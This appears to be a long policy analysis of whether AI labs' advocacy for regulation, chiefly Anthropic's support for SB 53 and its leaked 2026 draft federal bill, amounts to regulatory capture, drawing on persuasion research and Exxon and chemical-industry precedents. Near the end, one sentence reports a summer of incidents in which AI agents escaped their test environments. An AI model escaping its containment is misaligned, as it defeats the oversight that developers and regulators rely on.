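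The opposition to the bill doesn't fit the charge very well either. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless it was amended. If the law protected large technology companies from competition, their trade associations would have had a reason to support it. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, and the Assembly passed the final version 45 to 7.

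A narrower version of the charge is still plausible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want governments to write their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to meet the same standard. SB 53 does roughly that for Anthropic, which has had a published safety policy since 2023. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published frameworks by the time the bill passed, so Anthropic's advantage over its closest rivals was small. The law would have had more effect on labs that had done less safety work, but someone sincerely worried about careless labs would want that too.

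### Licenses and the power to block a model

Critics had a better target in 2023. Here is how Altman's licensing proposal compares with SB 53 and with the framework that Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Proposal | Who must comply | What applies to smaller developers | Can officials stop a release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's license, 2023 | Any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" | A different framework, which Altman did not spell out | Yes, by refusing or revoking a license |
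| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Basic facts about each model, incident reports and whistleblower protection | No; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Anthropic's framework, 2026 | Developers above 10^25 operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending | None of the duties | Yes, by an agency's order or through a court |

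A licensing requirement can hurt a new company in ways that a reporting duty can't. The newcomer has to wait for official approval before it can sell anything, while an established lab can keep selling the models it has already licensed. The delay hurts the newcomer more than the paperwork does, and hiring a larger compliance team wouldn't shorten the wait. A threshold based on capabilities adds uncertainty, because a company may not know whether it needs a license until it has paid to train the model. Altman wanted a high threshold and gentler treatment for start-ups, but he proposed no numbers, so nobody could check how well that would protect them.

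Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 doubted that barriers of this kind mattered. An economist at a think tank said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the price of training already keeps small companies out. This argument holds for companies that train the largest models from scratch, but not for those that adapt someone else's open model. The other expert, a think tank executive, said that because the labs had yet to commercialize their products successfully, they weren't trying to build barriers. That reason no longer holds. Kahn reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year.

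Sacks's comparison with a licensing office fits Altman's proposal better than Anthropic's. Under Altman's plan, a company would have had to apply and wait. Anthropic suggested two ways of blocking a dangerous model, and neither would make every model wait in line. Lines could still form if labs had to hire outside evaluators and there were too few of them.

The billion-dollar clause in Anthropic's framework deserves more suspicion than it has received. A newcomer that could threaten a leading lab is likely to spend billions of dollars on research long before it sells much, so the clause would apply to it while it is still a start-up. However, if testing and reporting cost such a company $5 million a year, that would be at most 0.5% of its research budget. And without the clause, a well-funded lab could build very dangerous models with no oversight until it had customers.

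A power to block releases would probably burden open-weight models most, because anyone can download and run them. If an official finds a problem in a model that a company runs on its own computers, the official can order the company to fix it or switch it off. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a cautious official would have good reason to be stricter with open releases from the start. Amodei said in August 2026 that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Anthropic has not yet said what those rules would be, so the effect on open models remains the part of the critics' case that it has answered least.

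Kahn defends regulation by comparing it to food safety rules for restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though big chains find those rules easier to follow. This shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars, and the public can recognize a bad meal more easily than a dangerous model.

### The opposite accusation

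Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" in the sense people trace to Stigler, in which established companies want strict rules to keep out newcomers. Many researchers use it for nearly the opposite complaint, that labs support weak rules so that governments won't pass strong ones. Wei and colleagues' own definition covers both, but it requires that industry influence produced a policy that harms the public interest, which nobody can establish about a bill that hasn't passed.

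"How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" draws on 17 interviews, one of them with a group. The interviewees included academics, current and former congressional staff, and policy experts at think tanks and advocacy groups in the US and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most worried about weak rules, and only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition. Interviewees described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

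These are informed opinions from a small group that the researchers recruited partly through people they knew. The interviewers also showed them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers. In early 2024 the US had no general-purpose AI law in force, so the experts were mostly predicting.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how the labs' safety work can itself hold off regulation. Yew and Judge read company statements alongside actual and proposed laws. They found the labs claiming that safety tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, in which a company promises extra safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous capability, but also that the science is too immature for binding law. Governments then work on improving the tests, which makes the voluntary commitments look more credible, and companies go on deciding for themselves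 what to do with the results. Yew and Judge don't say that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. They show that safety work could have this effect, but they don't measure how often officials dropped a rule because of it.

One of their examples is Anthropic. Amodei wrote in the company's 2024 response to SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." By 2026 Anthropic wanted the law to require outside evaluations despite that immaturity, so Yew and Judge's argument fits its earlier position much better. Their argument also fits Google's objection to the Massachusetts bill.

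Advocates of open source face the same accusation. Yew and Judge describe how Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and how the AI Alliance, which includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Since there is no agreed definition of "open source" for AI, a company that wins such an exemption can try to fit its own products into it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* criticizes large parts of the industry for fighting even SB 1047's narrow requirements "with all their might."

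In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found 249 instances of what they classed as capture in 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Sacks makes much the same arguments against Anthropic. News stories are a selective source, though, since journalists are more likely to cover a company's influence when it looks improper. An instance is also a reported tactic, which may not have changed any law.

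*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for input about AI, using language models to extract the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This does not fit the claim that businesses overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to the associations.

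Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies capture AI policy. Their data can't rule out capture through lobbying, testimony or the press, where they say industry has a large advantage. They also didn't record what each comment asked for, and their business category groups the labs with hundreds of other companies. The study therefore can't show whether any lab wanted rules that were too strict or too weak.

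The history of SB 53 gives the second accusation some support. In response to opponents, its backers dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The backers also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, a power that could have addressed opponents' worry about start-ups. A state department will only recommend changes each year, so if the computing threshold starts to catch small companies, the legislature will have to pass another law to fix it.

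Labs accused of wanting weak rules reply that a modest law that passes does more good than a strict one that a governor vetoes, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They also use Clark's argument that early, simple rules make a later overreaction less likely. Both arguments are reasonable, but a company that only wanted to forestall tougher laws would make them too, so what a lab does after the modest law passes is better evidence of its motives.

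By that measure, the two best-documented labs look different. Within a year of getting SB 53, Anthropic was asking for much stricter rules from Congress and in Massachusetts. After SB 53 passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", and in 2026 it argued that laws of about that strength should be the national standard. OpenAI's record fits the second accusation better than Anthropic's does, but it also fits a company that thinks the milder laws are about right and would rather follow one set of rules.

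## Do people believe a company that asks to be regulated?

Most people will never study the details of AI bills, so when an AI company asks for regulation, they have to guess why. Psychologists have studied such guesses since the 1960s and have generally found that speakers are more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interest. A company that asks to be regulated seems to fit this pattern, as long as the audience believes the regulation would restrain it.

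### Speakers who argue against their interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read a career criminal's views on the power of the courts. He failed to persuade them when he argued for more lenient courts, but when he argued for stricter ones, he was about as persuasive as a respected public official making the same argument.

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked into the reasons. Participants read about a pollution dispute in a small western town. The main local company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk polluting the river for good. The researchers worded the description so that participants would start out neutral. Participants then read a campaign speech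 for the environmental side by a lawyer running for mayor. Some learned whether he had past connections to industrial or environmental interests. Some learned whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

The speech was more persuasive when it defied what these facts led people to expect. People thought a lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but had a distorted view of the issue, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. They thought a lawyer who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere, which the researchers called a reporting bias. In both cases, they judged the lawyer's position less valid.

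People may doubt an AI lab's support for regulation for two reasons. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so some listeners may decide that they sincerely believe in the danger but would do so whatever the evidence. Others may think the company is saying what cautious customers and regulators like to hear. Either way, people expect Anthropic to support a safety bill. If the theory is right that unexpected endorsements are more persuasive, the same endorsement from Meta, which opposed SB 1047, would persuade more people.

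Wood lists about ten other studies with broadly similar results, but the effect did not always appear, and few of the researchers had checked what their participants expected the speaker to say. She also suggests a limit that could matter in a polarized debate. People who strongly disagree with a position may refuse to believe that the facts led anyone to it, so they look for a hidden motive even when the speaker seems to have none. She set out to test this in her own study, using student interviews about pornography on campus.

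### The biased adviser

The political scientist Randall Calvert reached a related conclusion in 1985 by asking how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A biased adviser's unexpected recommendation warns a leader about a proposal's dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a senator thinks a safety bill has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. A neutral adviser would back a worthwhile bill 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so this adviser's support should raise the senator's confidence to 80%. An adviser who dislikes regulation would back a worthwhile bill only 40% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, so this adviser's support should raise it to 95%. If the adviser who dislikes regulation opposes the bill, the senator's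 confidence should fall only to 38%, because that adviser opposes most bills anyway.

The value of a lab's advice depends on whether the listener thinks the lab favors or opposes regulation. Someone who believes that Anthropic wants heavy regulation should learn little from its endorsements and a lot from its hesitations, such as its lukewarm letter to Newsom about SB 1047. Someone who assumes that every company dislikes being regulated should learn more from the endorsements than from the hesitations.

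Calvert also showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker should seek out advisers who share their leanings. A legislator who doubts the need for AI laws and mostly listens to other doubters is therefore not necessarily closed-minded. But one skeptical investor who changed sides would probably move that legislator more than a tenth endorsement from Anthropic would.

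### How much an endorsement should change someone's mind

Calvert's argument is about whether the bill is good. People also use endorsements to judge whether the lab is sincere, and that judgment depends partly on what the lab gives up by endorsing the bill. A costly signal is an act that persuades because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it.

An observer might give a 30% chance that a lab is sincere about safety and a 70% chance that it only wants to protect its profits. If a sincere lab would endorse a certain bill 80% of the time, then among 100 such labs the observer would expect 30 to be sincere and 24 of those to endorse the bill.

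Suppose 30 of 100 labs sincerely want regulation, and 24 of those 30 would endorse a particular bill. If the bill would hurt a lab's rivals more than the lab, a self-interested lab might endorse it 60% of the time, which adds 42 endorsements from the other 70 labs. Then 24 of the 66 endorsements would be sincere, so an endorsement should raise an observer's belief in the lab's sincerity only from 30% to 36%.

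If the bill would be expensive for the lab, a self-interested lab might endorse it 10% of the time, which gives 7 self-interested endorsements. Then 24 of the 31 endorsements are sincere, and an observer's belief that the lab is sincere should rise to 77%. The middle row of the table is for an observer who thinks the bill is equally likely to be either kind.

| What the observer thinks of the bill | Chance that a self-interested lab endorses it | Belief in sincerity after an endorsement | Belief in sincerity if the lab doesn't endorse |
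| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It hurts rivals more | 60% | 36% | 18% |
| It could be either | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| It is costly to the lab | 10% | 77% | 9% |

The regulatory capture charge works by moving people up this table. If a critic raises a serious suspicion that a bill would hurt start-ups, even without proving it, the lab loses most of what it would have gained by endorsing the bill.

An observer who initially gives the lab only a 5% chance of being sincere should end up at 30% even after the costly endorsement. A second costly endorsement would raise belief from 77% to 96% if it were independent of the first. It would raise belief by less than that, because a self-interested lab that backed one costly bill to look responsible would probably back the next for the same reason.

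Nobody has measured how often self-interested labs endorse bills, so the percentages are only illustrative, and real companies have mixed motives. But the example helps sort the labs' actual positions. SB 53 mostly required things that Anthropic already did, which puts it near the top row. A government power to block releases belongs nearer the bottom, because it could stop the lab's most valuable product. However, a lab also risks less by endorsing a bill that is unlikely to pass. A self-interested lab could safely ask Congress for very strict rules if it were sure that Congress would refuse. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations may therefore be a stronger signal than its federal framework, because one chamber there has already passed them.

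### What survey experiments have found

The experiments closest to the labs' situation are mostly about climate policy. In *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*, Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025) tested how people respond when told that rules go easy on big companies. Critics say roughly the same about AI regulation.

In February 2023 they surveyed 2,000 Americans. One group of 800 read that new climate rules would be "especially costly for small and medium-sized companies", some of which might close, and would do less harm to large ones. Another 800 read the same claims, but with heavily polluting companies hurt more and cleaner ones hurt less. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for new regulations on businesses' emissions on a seven-point scale from "Totally oppose" to "Totally favor".

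The people who read about small companies were significantly less supportive than either of the other groups. The text about polluters made almost no difference compared with reading nothing. Menon and colleagues also found that the text about small companies lowered support, compared with the text about polluters, by 0.57 points among people with more negative views of big business and by 0.31 points among those with more positive views. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for factors such as age, income and party.

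Some people already hold the belief behind this effect. In a separate survey of 2,000 Americans, 21% said large companies would find climate rules easiest to comply with, and 21% said small and medium-sized ones would find them hardest. Being seen as the winners is especially risky for large companies because they are less popular than small ones. Menon and colleagues cite a 2022 Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans viewed small businesses positively and 46% viewed big ones that way.

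This experiment is good evidence that an accusation of regulatory capture can damage a rule as well as the company that backs it. It is weaker evidence of how long the damage lasts, because people answered on the same page as the text they had just read. The text also didn't mention any company asking for the rules, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a company's endorsement.

Hartmann, Stuckatz and colleagues (2026), in *Can interest groups shape public opinion?*, tested endorsements in 2022 by showing 9,000 people in Germany and the UK material about subsidies for electric cars or a tax on carbon emissions. The supporter was Greenpeace alone, Greenpeace in a coalition that included business groups and trade unions, either of these with a public protest, or nobody. The material came as plain text, a flyer or a video. Participants then said how they would vote in a referendum and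 could sign a letter, which the researchers sent to the responsible minister.

The messages raised support for the car subsidy, but an unsigned flyer worked as well as one with Greenpeace's name on it, and adding business groups and unions made no difference. Only the video changed how people said they would vote on the carbon tax. More people signed a letter in favor of the tax when Greenpeace alone endorsed it, which was the only sign that the messenger mattered.

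In the subsidy experiment, endorsements did raise people's estimates of public support by around 7 to 12 percentage points, though one of the four increases was not statistically significant. A lab's support might similarly help a bill by making it look more widely accepted.

Hartmann and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments and found mixed results. In an American study, arguments for immigration mostly had no effect, whoever made them. In a Danish field experiment, online flyers about the privacy and security risks of smart TVs didn't change attitudes, though people who saw a single group's flyer changed some of their behavior as consumers.

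None of these experiments used an AI lab as the messenger, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Greenpeace is a poor stand-in because people expect it to support climate policy. Its endorsement is like the environmental lawyer's speech, and the research on surprising speakers would predict a weak effect. A closer test would tell one group that an AI lab supports a bill, tell a second that the lab supports it despite a specific large cost to itself, and tell a third nothing about the lab. That would show whether the cost to the lab affects how the public responds to its support. Legislators might respond to that cost even if voters don't, since judging who would bear a bill's costs is part of their job.

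### Distrusting the company and wanting the rule

Polls suggest that AI companies start with little credibility. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Still, 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

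Gallup found similar support for rules that spring. Eighty percent of respondents preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Anthropic's Massachusetts poll fits this pattern, though it measured support for the state's AI package, not trust in Anthropic.

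None of these questions asked whether AI companies should help write the rules. The closest is from an older poll, which YouGov ran in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors regulation. 82% of American voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. But someone who doesn't trust companies to regulate themselves could still be happy for them to testify or suggest amendments.

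Low trust in the companies is consistent with strong support for rules, because people who expect a company to cut corners have more reason to want a law. They can want outside evaluators for Anthropic without believing Anthropic's reasons for wanting them. Hartmann and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since people responded to the flyer's case for the subsidy without knowing who was making it.

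That makes the public's distrust less of a problem for a lab than it looks, but only while people see the rule as a restraint on the lab. If they come to think the lab will profit from the rule, their distrust becomes a reason to oppose it. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, the people who liked big business least turned most sharply against the regulation when they read that big business would cope with it easily.

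## What happens when private lobbying falls short of public advocacy?

Outsiders usually see only the rules a lab asks for in public. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill angered people who had spent two years defending Anthropic against the charge of wanting too much regulation, because they thought it was too weak.

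### How the draft would have worked

The draft bill relied on independent evaluators to find dangerous models and on a federal judge to stop them. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce.

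Commerce would then need a federal court order to block the model, and could seek one only for a foreseeable and imminent risk. The possible harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and exceed SB 53's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes what would happen in court. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either of them, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the judge would have no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

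The draft would also have stopped any other agency or official from suspending a model and overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States would have kept their child safety and civil rights laws.

### The bill already before Congress

Critics compared all this with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill has two tiers of outside checks. According to Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, a large developer must hire an auditor to certify that it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer must also have a licensed "independent verification organization" judge whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. The second check matters more because a company could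 pass the first by following a bad framework.

The FRONTIER Act would create a new under secretary of commerce to license and oversee these organizations and receive incident reports, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including one used only inside a lab, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

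Here is how the two bills compare with the framework that Anthropic had published in June:

| | Anthropic's public framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who vouches for evaluators | Governments and industry set standards | Evaluators certify themselves | Commerce licenses them |
| Who can block a model | An agency, or a court at an agency's request | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Commerce, by emergency order |
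| When they can block it | "Significant risk of catastrophic harm" | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the damage threshold | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; states also can't suspend models over catastrophic risk | Overridden on transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
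| How the rules get stricter | Start lighter, then adapt | Congress passes another law | Commerce writes new rules within limits set by Congress |

Some of the criticism is weaker than it first looks. The FRONTIER Act also limits Commerce to imminent risks and overrides state laws. Hashim finds the two bills mostly alike on preemption, apart from the clause on suspending models. In June, Anthropic had already named a court process as one option. The damage threshold came from California law.

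The gap is largest in the first and last rows. Anthropic publicly called for standards for evaluators and rules that could tighten as models improved, but its draft included neither. The draft also gave up state powers without providing the strong federal law that Anthropic had said should come first.

Hashim does credit the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in a few areas, such as companies' security practices, failures to contain a model, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

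### What the critics argued

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that evaluators who need no license will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. This problem is familiar wherever companies choose and pay their own inspectors, and one of the usual remedies is a license the government can revoke. The draft would make the problem worse because the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab, as Mowshowitz pointed out.

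Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is today. If he is right, the draft directly contradicted the June framework, in which Anthropic asked for more power to block models than existing law provides.

Others objected to how permanent the rules would be. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic was in a poor position to disagree, because a company that expects its technology to change quickly has little reason to want rules that only Congress can update. A month before the leak, its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing drastically faster than it had been and that developers had to slow down.

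Anthropic was still circulating the draft in September, two months after the FRONTIER Act's introduction. The critics' broadest complaint was that legislators who wanted a weaker law could now point out that even the lab best known for caution would accept one. Mowshowitz described the draft as an "anchor", the first offer that shapes the rest of a negotiation.

### Anthropic's two replies

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days. He said that policymakers had asked for the text and that it left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as those in Amodei's essay were too new to have been put into legal language.

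He conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety law only with a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be "scalpel-like". Anthropic would revise the wording to make clear states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But he also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere, so a bill that ignored them might not advance.

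He conceded less on the power to block models. He argued that this power is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, as they do when the government acts against urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are ordinary, so a judge can sensibly weigh harms against benefits, but a mistake with an advanced model might be impossible to undo. He added that even the workplace law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. Mowshowitz wanted the government to be able to take a model down and argue about it afterwards.

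Amodei himself replied on December 7 in a long post on X. Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about legislation and that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei disagreed strongly. According to the translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车"？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, he promised that Anthropic would support the five elements he had set out the month before in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on how fast AI can be used to build better AI, and the power to hold back models on safety grounds. He also said that federal law should mainly be a floor that states can build on.

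Anthropic's CEO took responsibility for two mistakes in the draft. His team had made it look like a finished bill and had written the preemption clause too broadly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought the team had gone beyond its task.

He also said that he had never read the draft. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, he explained that the draft was not a serious attempt to pass a law. In a real campaign, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text. He contrasted this with his work on SB 1047 in 2024, when he sketched several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the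 governor.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help Anthropic much. Congressional staff who received the draft couldn't have known that the chief executive hadn't read it, and they could reasonably assume it reflected what the company wanted. The explanation also fits poorly with Cimino's reply, which defended the reasoning behind the court process instead of dismissing the text as a rough exercise.

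The post set off a second backlash from the opposite direction. In it, Amodei described pushing for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and playing a key part in the Illinois law. One user asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws and accused him of trying to control who can develop AI. Within two months, Anthropic had faced both versions of the capture charge, both based on the same episode.

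### Compromise or self-protection?

Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. Mowshowitz similarly thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

The text offers some support for this, since most of the disputed clauses limit officials' discretion. Judicial review without deference to the Commerce Department protects against a hostile department, as does a ban on suspensions by other agencies. Even the lack of licensing for evaluators fits, because an administration with a grudge against Anthropic could refuse a license to any evaluator who gave the company a clean report.

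Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that within days of the June framework's publication, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. The timing also suggests why a company might well want a judge involved.

But this explanation has three problems. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it published the bolder June framework, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted at the time, so official hostility didn't stop it from asking for a strong blocking power. It was also wary of such powers before the Trump administration took office. In a July 2024 letter on SB 1047, it asked California to narrow the state's power to act against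 a developer before any harm had occurred. And if Anthropic had mainly feared Washington, it should have wanted to keep the states strong, but the draft weakened them. Cimino also said that the draft left export controls alone, in which case it would not have prevented the June withdrawal.

The other view is that the draft was an ordinary opening compromise. Companies that want a law to pass often propose what they think a divided Congress will accept, and Cimino's remark about reluctant members suggests that Anthropic did this with preemption. But negotiators normally start by asking for more than they expect to get, and Anthropic asked for less than a bipartisan bill already contained on the subject it cares about most. That would make sense if Anthropic believed the FRONTIER Act couldn't pass, but neither Cimino nor Amodei gave that as the reason.

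Probably no single explanation fits the whole draft. Self-protection best explains the court clauses, and a desire to win votes best explains preemption. The unlicensed evaluators are harder to excuse by either motive, and the critics' simpler explanation, that the draft suited Anthropic's business, is more convincing there. If the team went beyond its task, as Amodei said, that might explain why the parts fit together so badly.

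The leak changed Anthropic's stated position from a broad federal override to a federal floor in seven weeks, though outsiders can't tell how much of that shift the company would have made anyway. The draft never became a bill, and by early December the main proposals in Congress had moved away from it. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and none of the three leading federal proposals would override stronger state laws. The leak explains only part of the change in Congress, which also had other causes, including a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments.

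### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

This has happened to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to lighten its AI Act. TIME based its report on documents it obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests.

The Act puts the heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as "high risk", such as those used in hiring or policing. In 2022 some European lawmakers wanted to put general-purpose systems in that class, whatever people used them for. OpenAI objected in a meeting with Commission officials that June and in a seven-page paper that September. It argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high risk by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 set separate,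 lighter duties for general-purpose systems instead of treating them as inherently high risk.

OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked for its comments, which drew on its experience deploying GPT-3, and that the AI Act had changed a great deal since. It said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The contradiction is smaller than the headline suggested. The license Altman proposed was for models above a high capability threshold, and GPT-3 would probably have fallen below it. The lobbying also came before his testimony, so OpenAI could have changed its mind in between, as many people did after ChatGPT appeared. Still, Altman was touring world capitals and praising regulation at the time of the report. In London that May, he had said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

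The report came out six days after the Parliament's vote, too late to affect it. The final law, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, which is more than OpenAI had asked for. Nothing suggests that the disclosure led to these requirements. It hurt OpenAI mostly by giving critics an example they still cite when the company endorses a rule.

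### Exxon's talking point

ExxonMobil had publicly supported a tax on carbon emissions since 2009. In 2021 Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's investigative arm, had someone pose as a recruiter to interview Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist in Washington. Channel 4 News broadcast the recording that June. McCoy said nobody was going to propose a tax on all Americans, that the company knew this, and that supporting one "gives us a talking point".

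McCoy described a different kind of gap. He said that Exxon risked little by supporting a carbon tax because the tax would never happen, not that the company was lobbying against it. Endorsements of doomed bills carry little weight because people suspect this motive. McCoy was also trying to impress a possible employer, so he may have exaggerated how clever Exxon had been. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, apologized and said that the comments did not represent the company's position.

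No carbon tax bill was close to passing, so the recording's more direct effects were on Exxon itself. In August 2021 the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns for a carbon tax and counted Exxon among its founding members, suspended the company. That October, a House committee questioned Woods under oath about the oil industry's record on climate change.

The Council had gained the most from Exxon's support. A company that loses credibility this way tends to lose it first with its allies, because its opponents never believed it. Much the same happened to Anthropic in October 2026, when the angriest responses came from groups such as Encode that had fought for the same state laws.

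### A name in a file

The chemical industry's case ended better for the bill. By 2015 almost everyone agreed that the main American law on toxic chemicals, from 1976, had failed, and the American Chemistry Council, the industry's largest trade association, publicly supported replacing it. Senators Tom Udall, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so. Hearst Newspapers then reported that Udall's office had circulated a draft as a Word file whose properties listed the American Chemistry Council as the company of origin.

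The Council answered that the label didn't prove its staff had written the document. Udall's office said that it had written the draft itself, and that the name had probably got there when the Council, one of many groups the office had consulted, saved a copy and sent it back. Both explanations are possible, since a word processor can attach a company's name to a file that someone there has only edited. Senator Barbara Boxer, who had a rival bill, took the label as proof that the industry had written the law.

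As with Anthropic's draft, the main dispute was over how far the federal law would override state laws. Democrats on the Senate environment committee negotiated more room for state rules, and the committee approved the bill 15 to 5 that April. The House passed the final version 403 to 12 in May 2016, and President Obama signed it the next month. The law still limits what states can do, but by then few legislators could call it the industry's bill, because their colleagues had rewritten so much of it.

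The Council's support for reform was also sincere, while Exxon's may not have been. It wanted one national system that customers would trust, and it kept working for the bill after the embarrassment. Suspicion about a bill's origin seems to do less harm when other people can amend the bill than when it reaches the public as a company's finished product.

### Research on hidden political activity

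Timothy Werner, a business scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, studied how investors respond when a company's hidden political activity becomes public. In 2014, a group linked to the Republican Governors Association accidentally exposed a list of corporate donors that it had no legal duty to disclose. Werner's *Investor Reaction to Covert Corporate Political Activity* (2017) is an event study of that leak. It compares how the companies' shares moved around the date with how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market.

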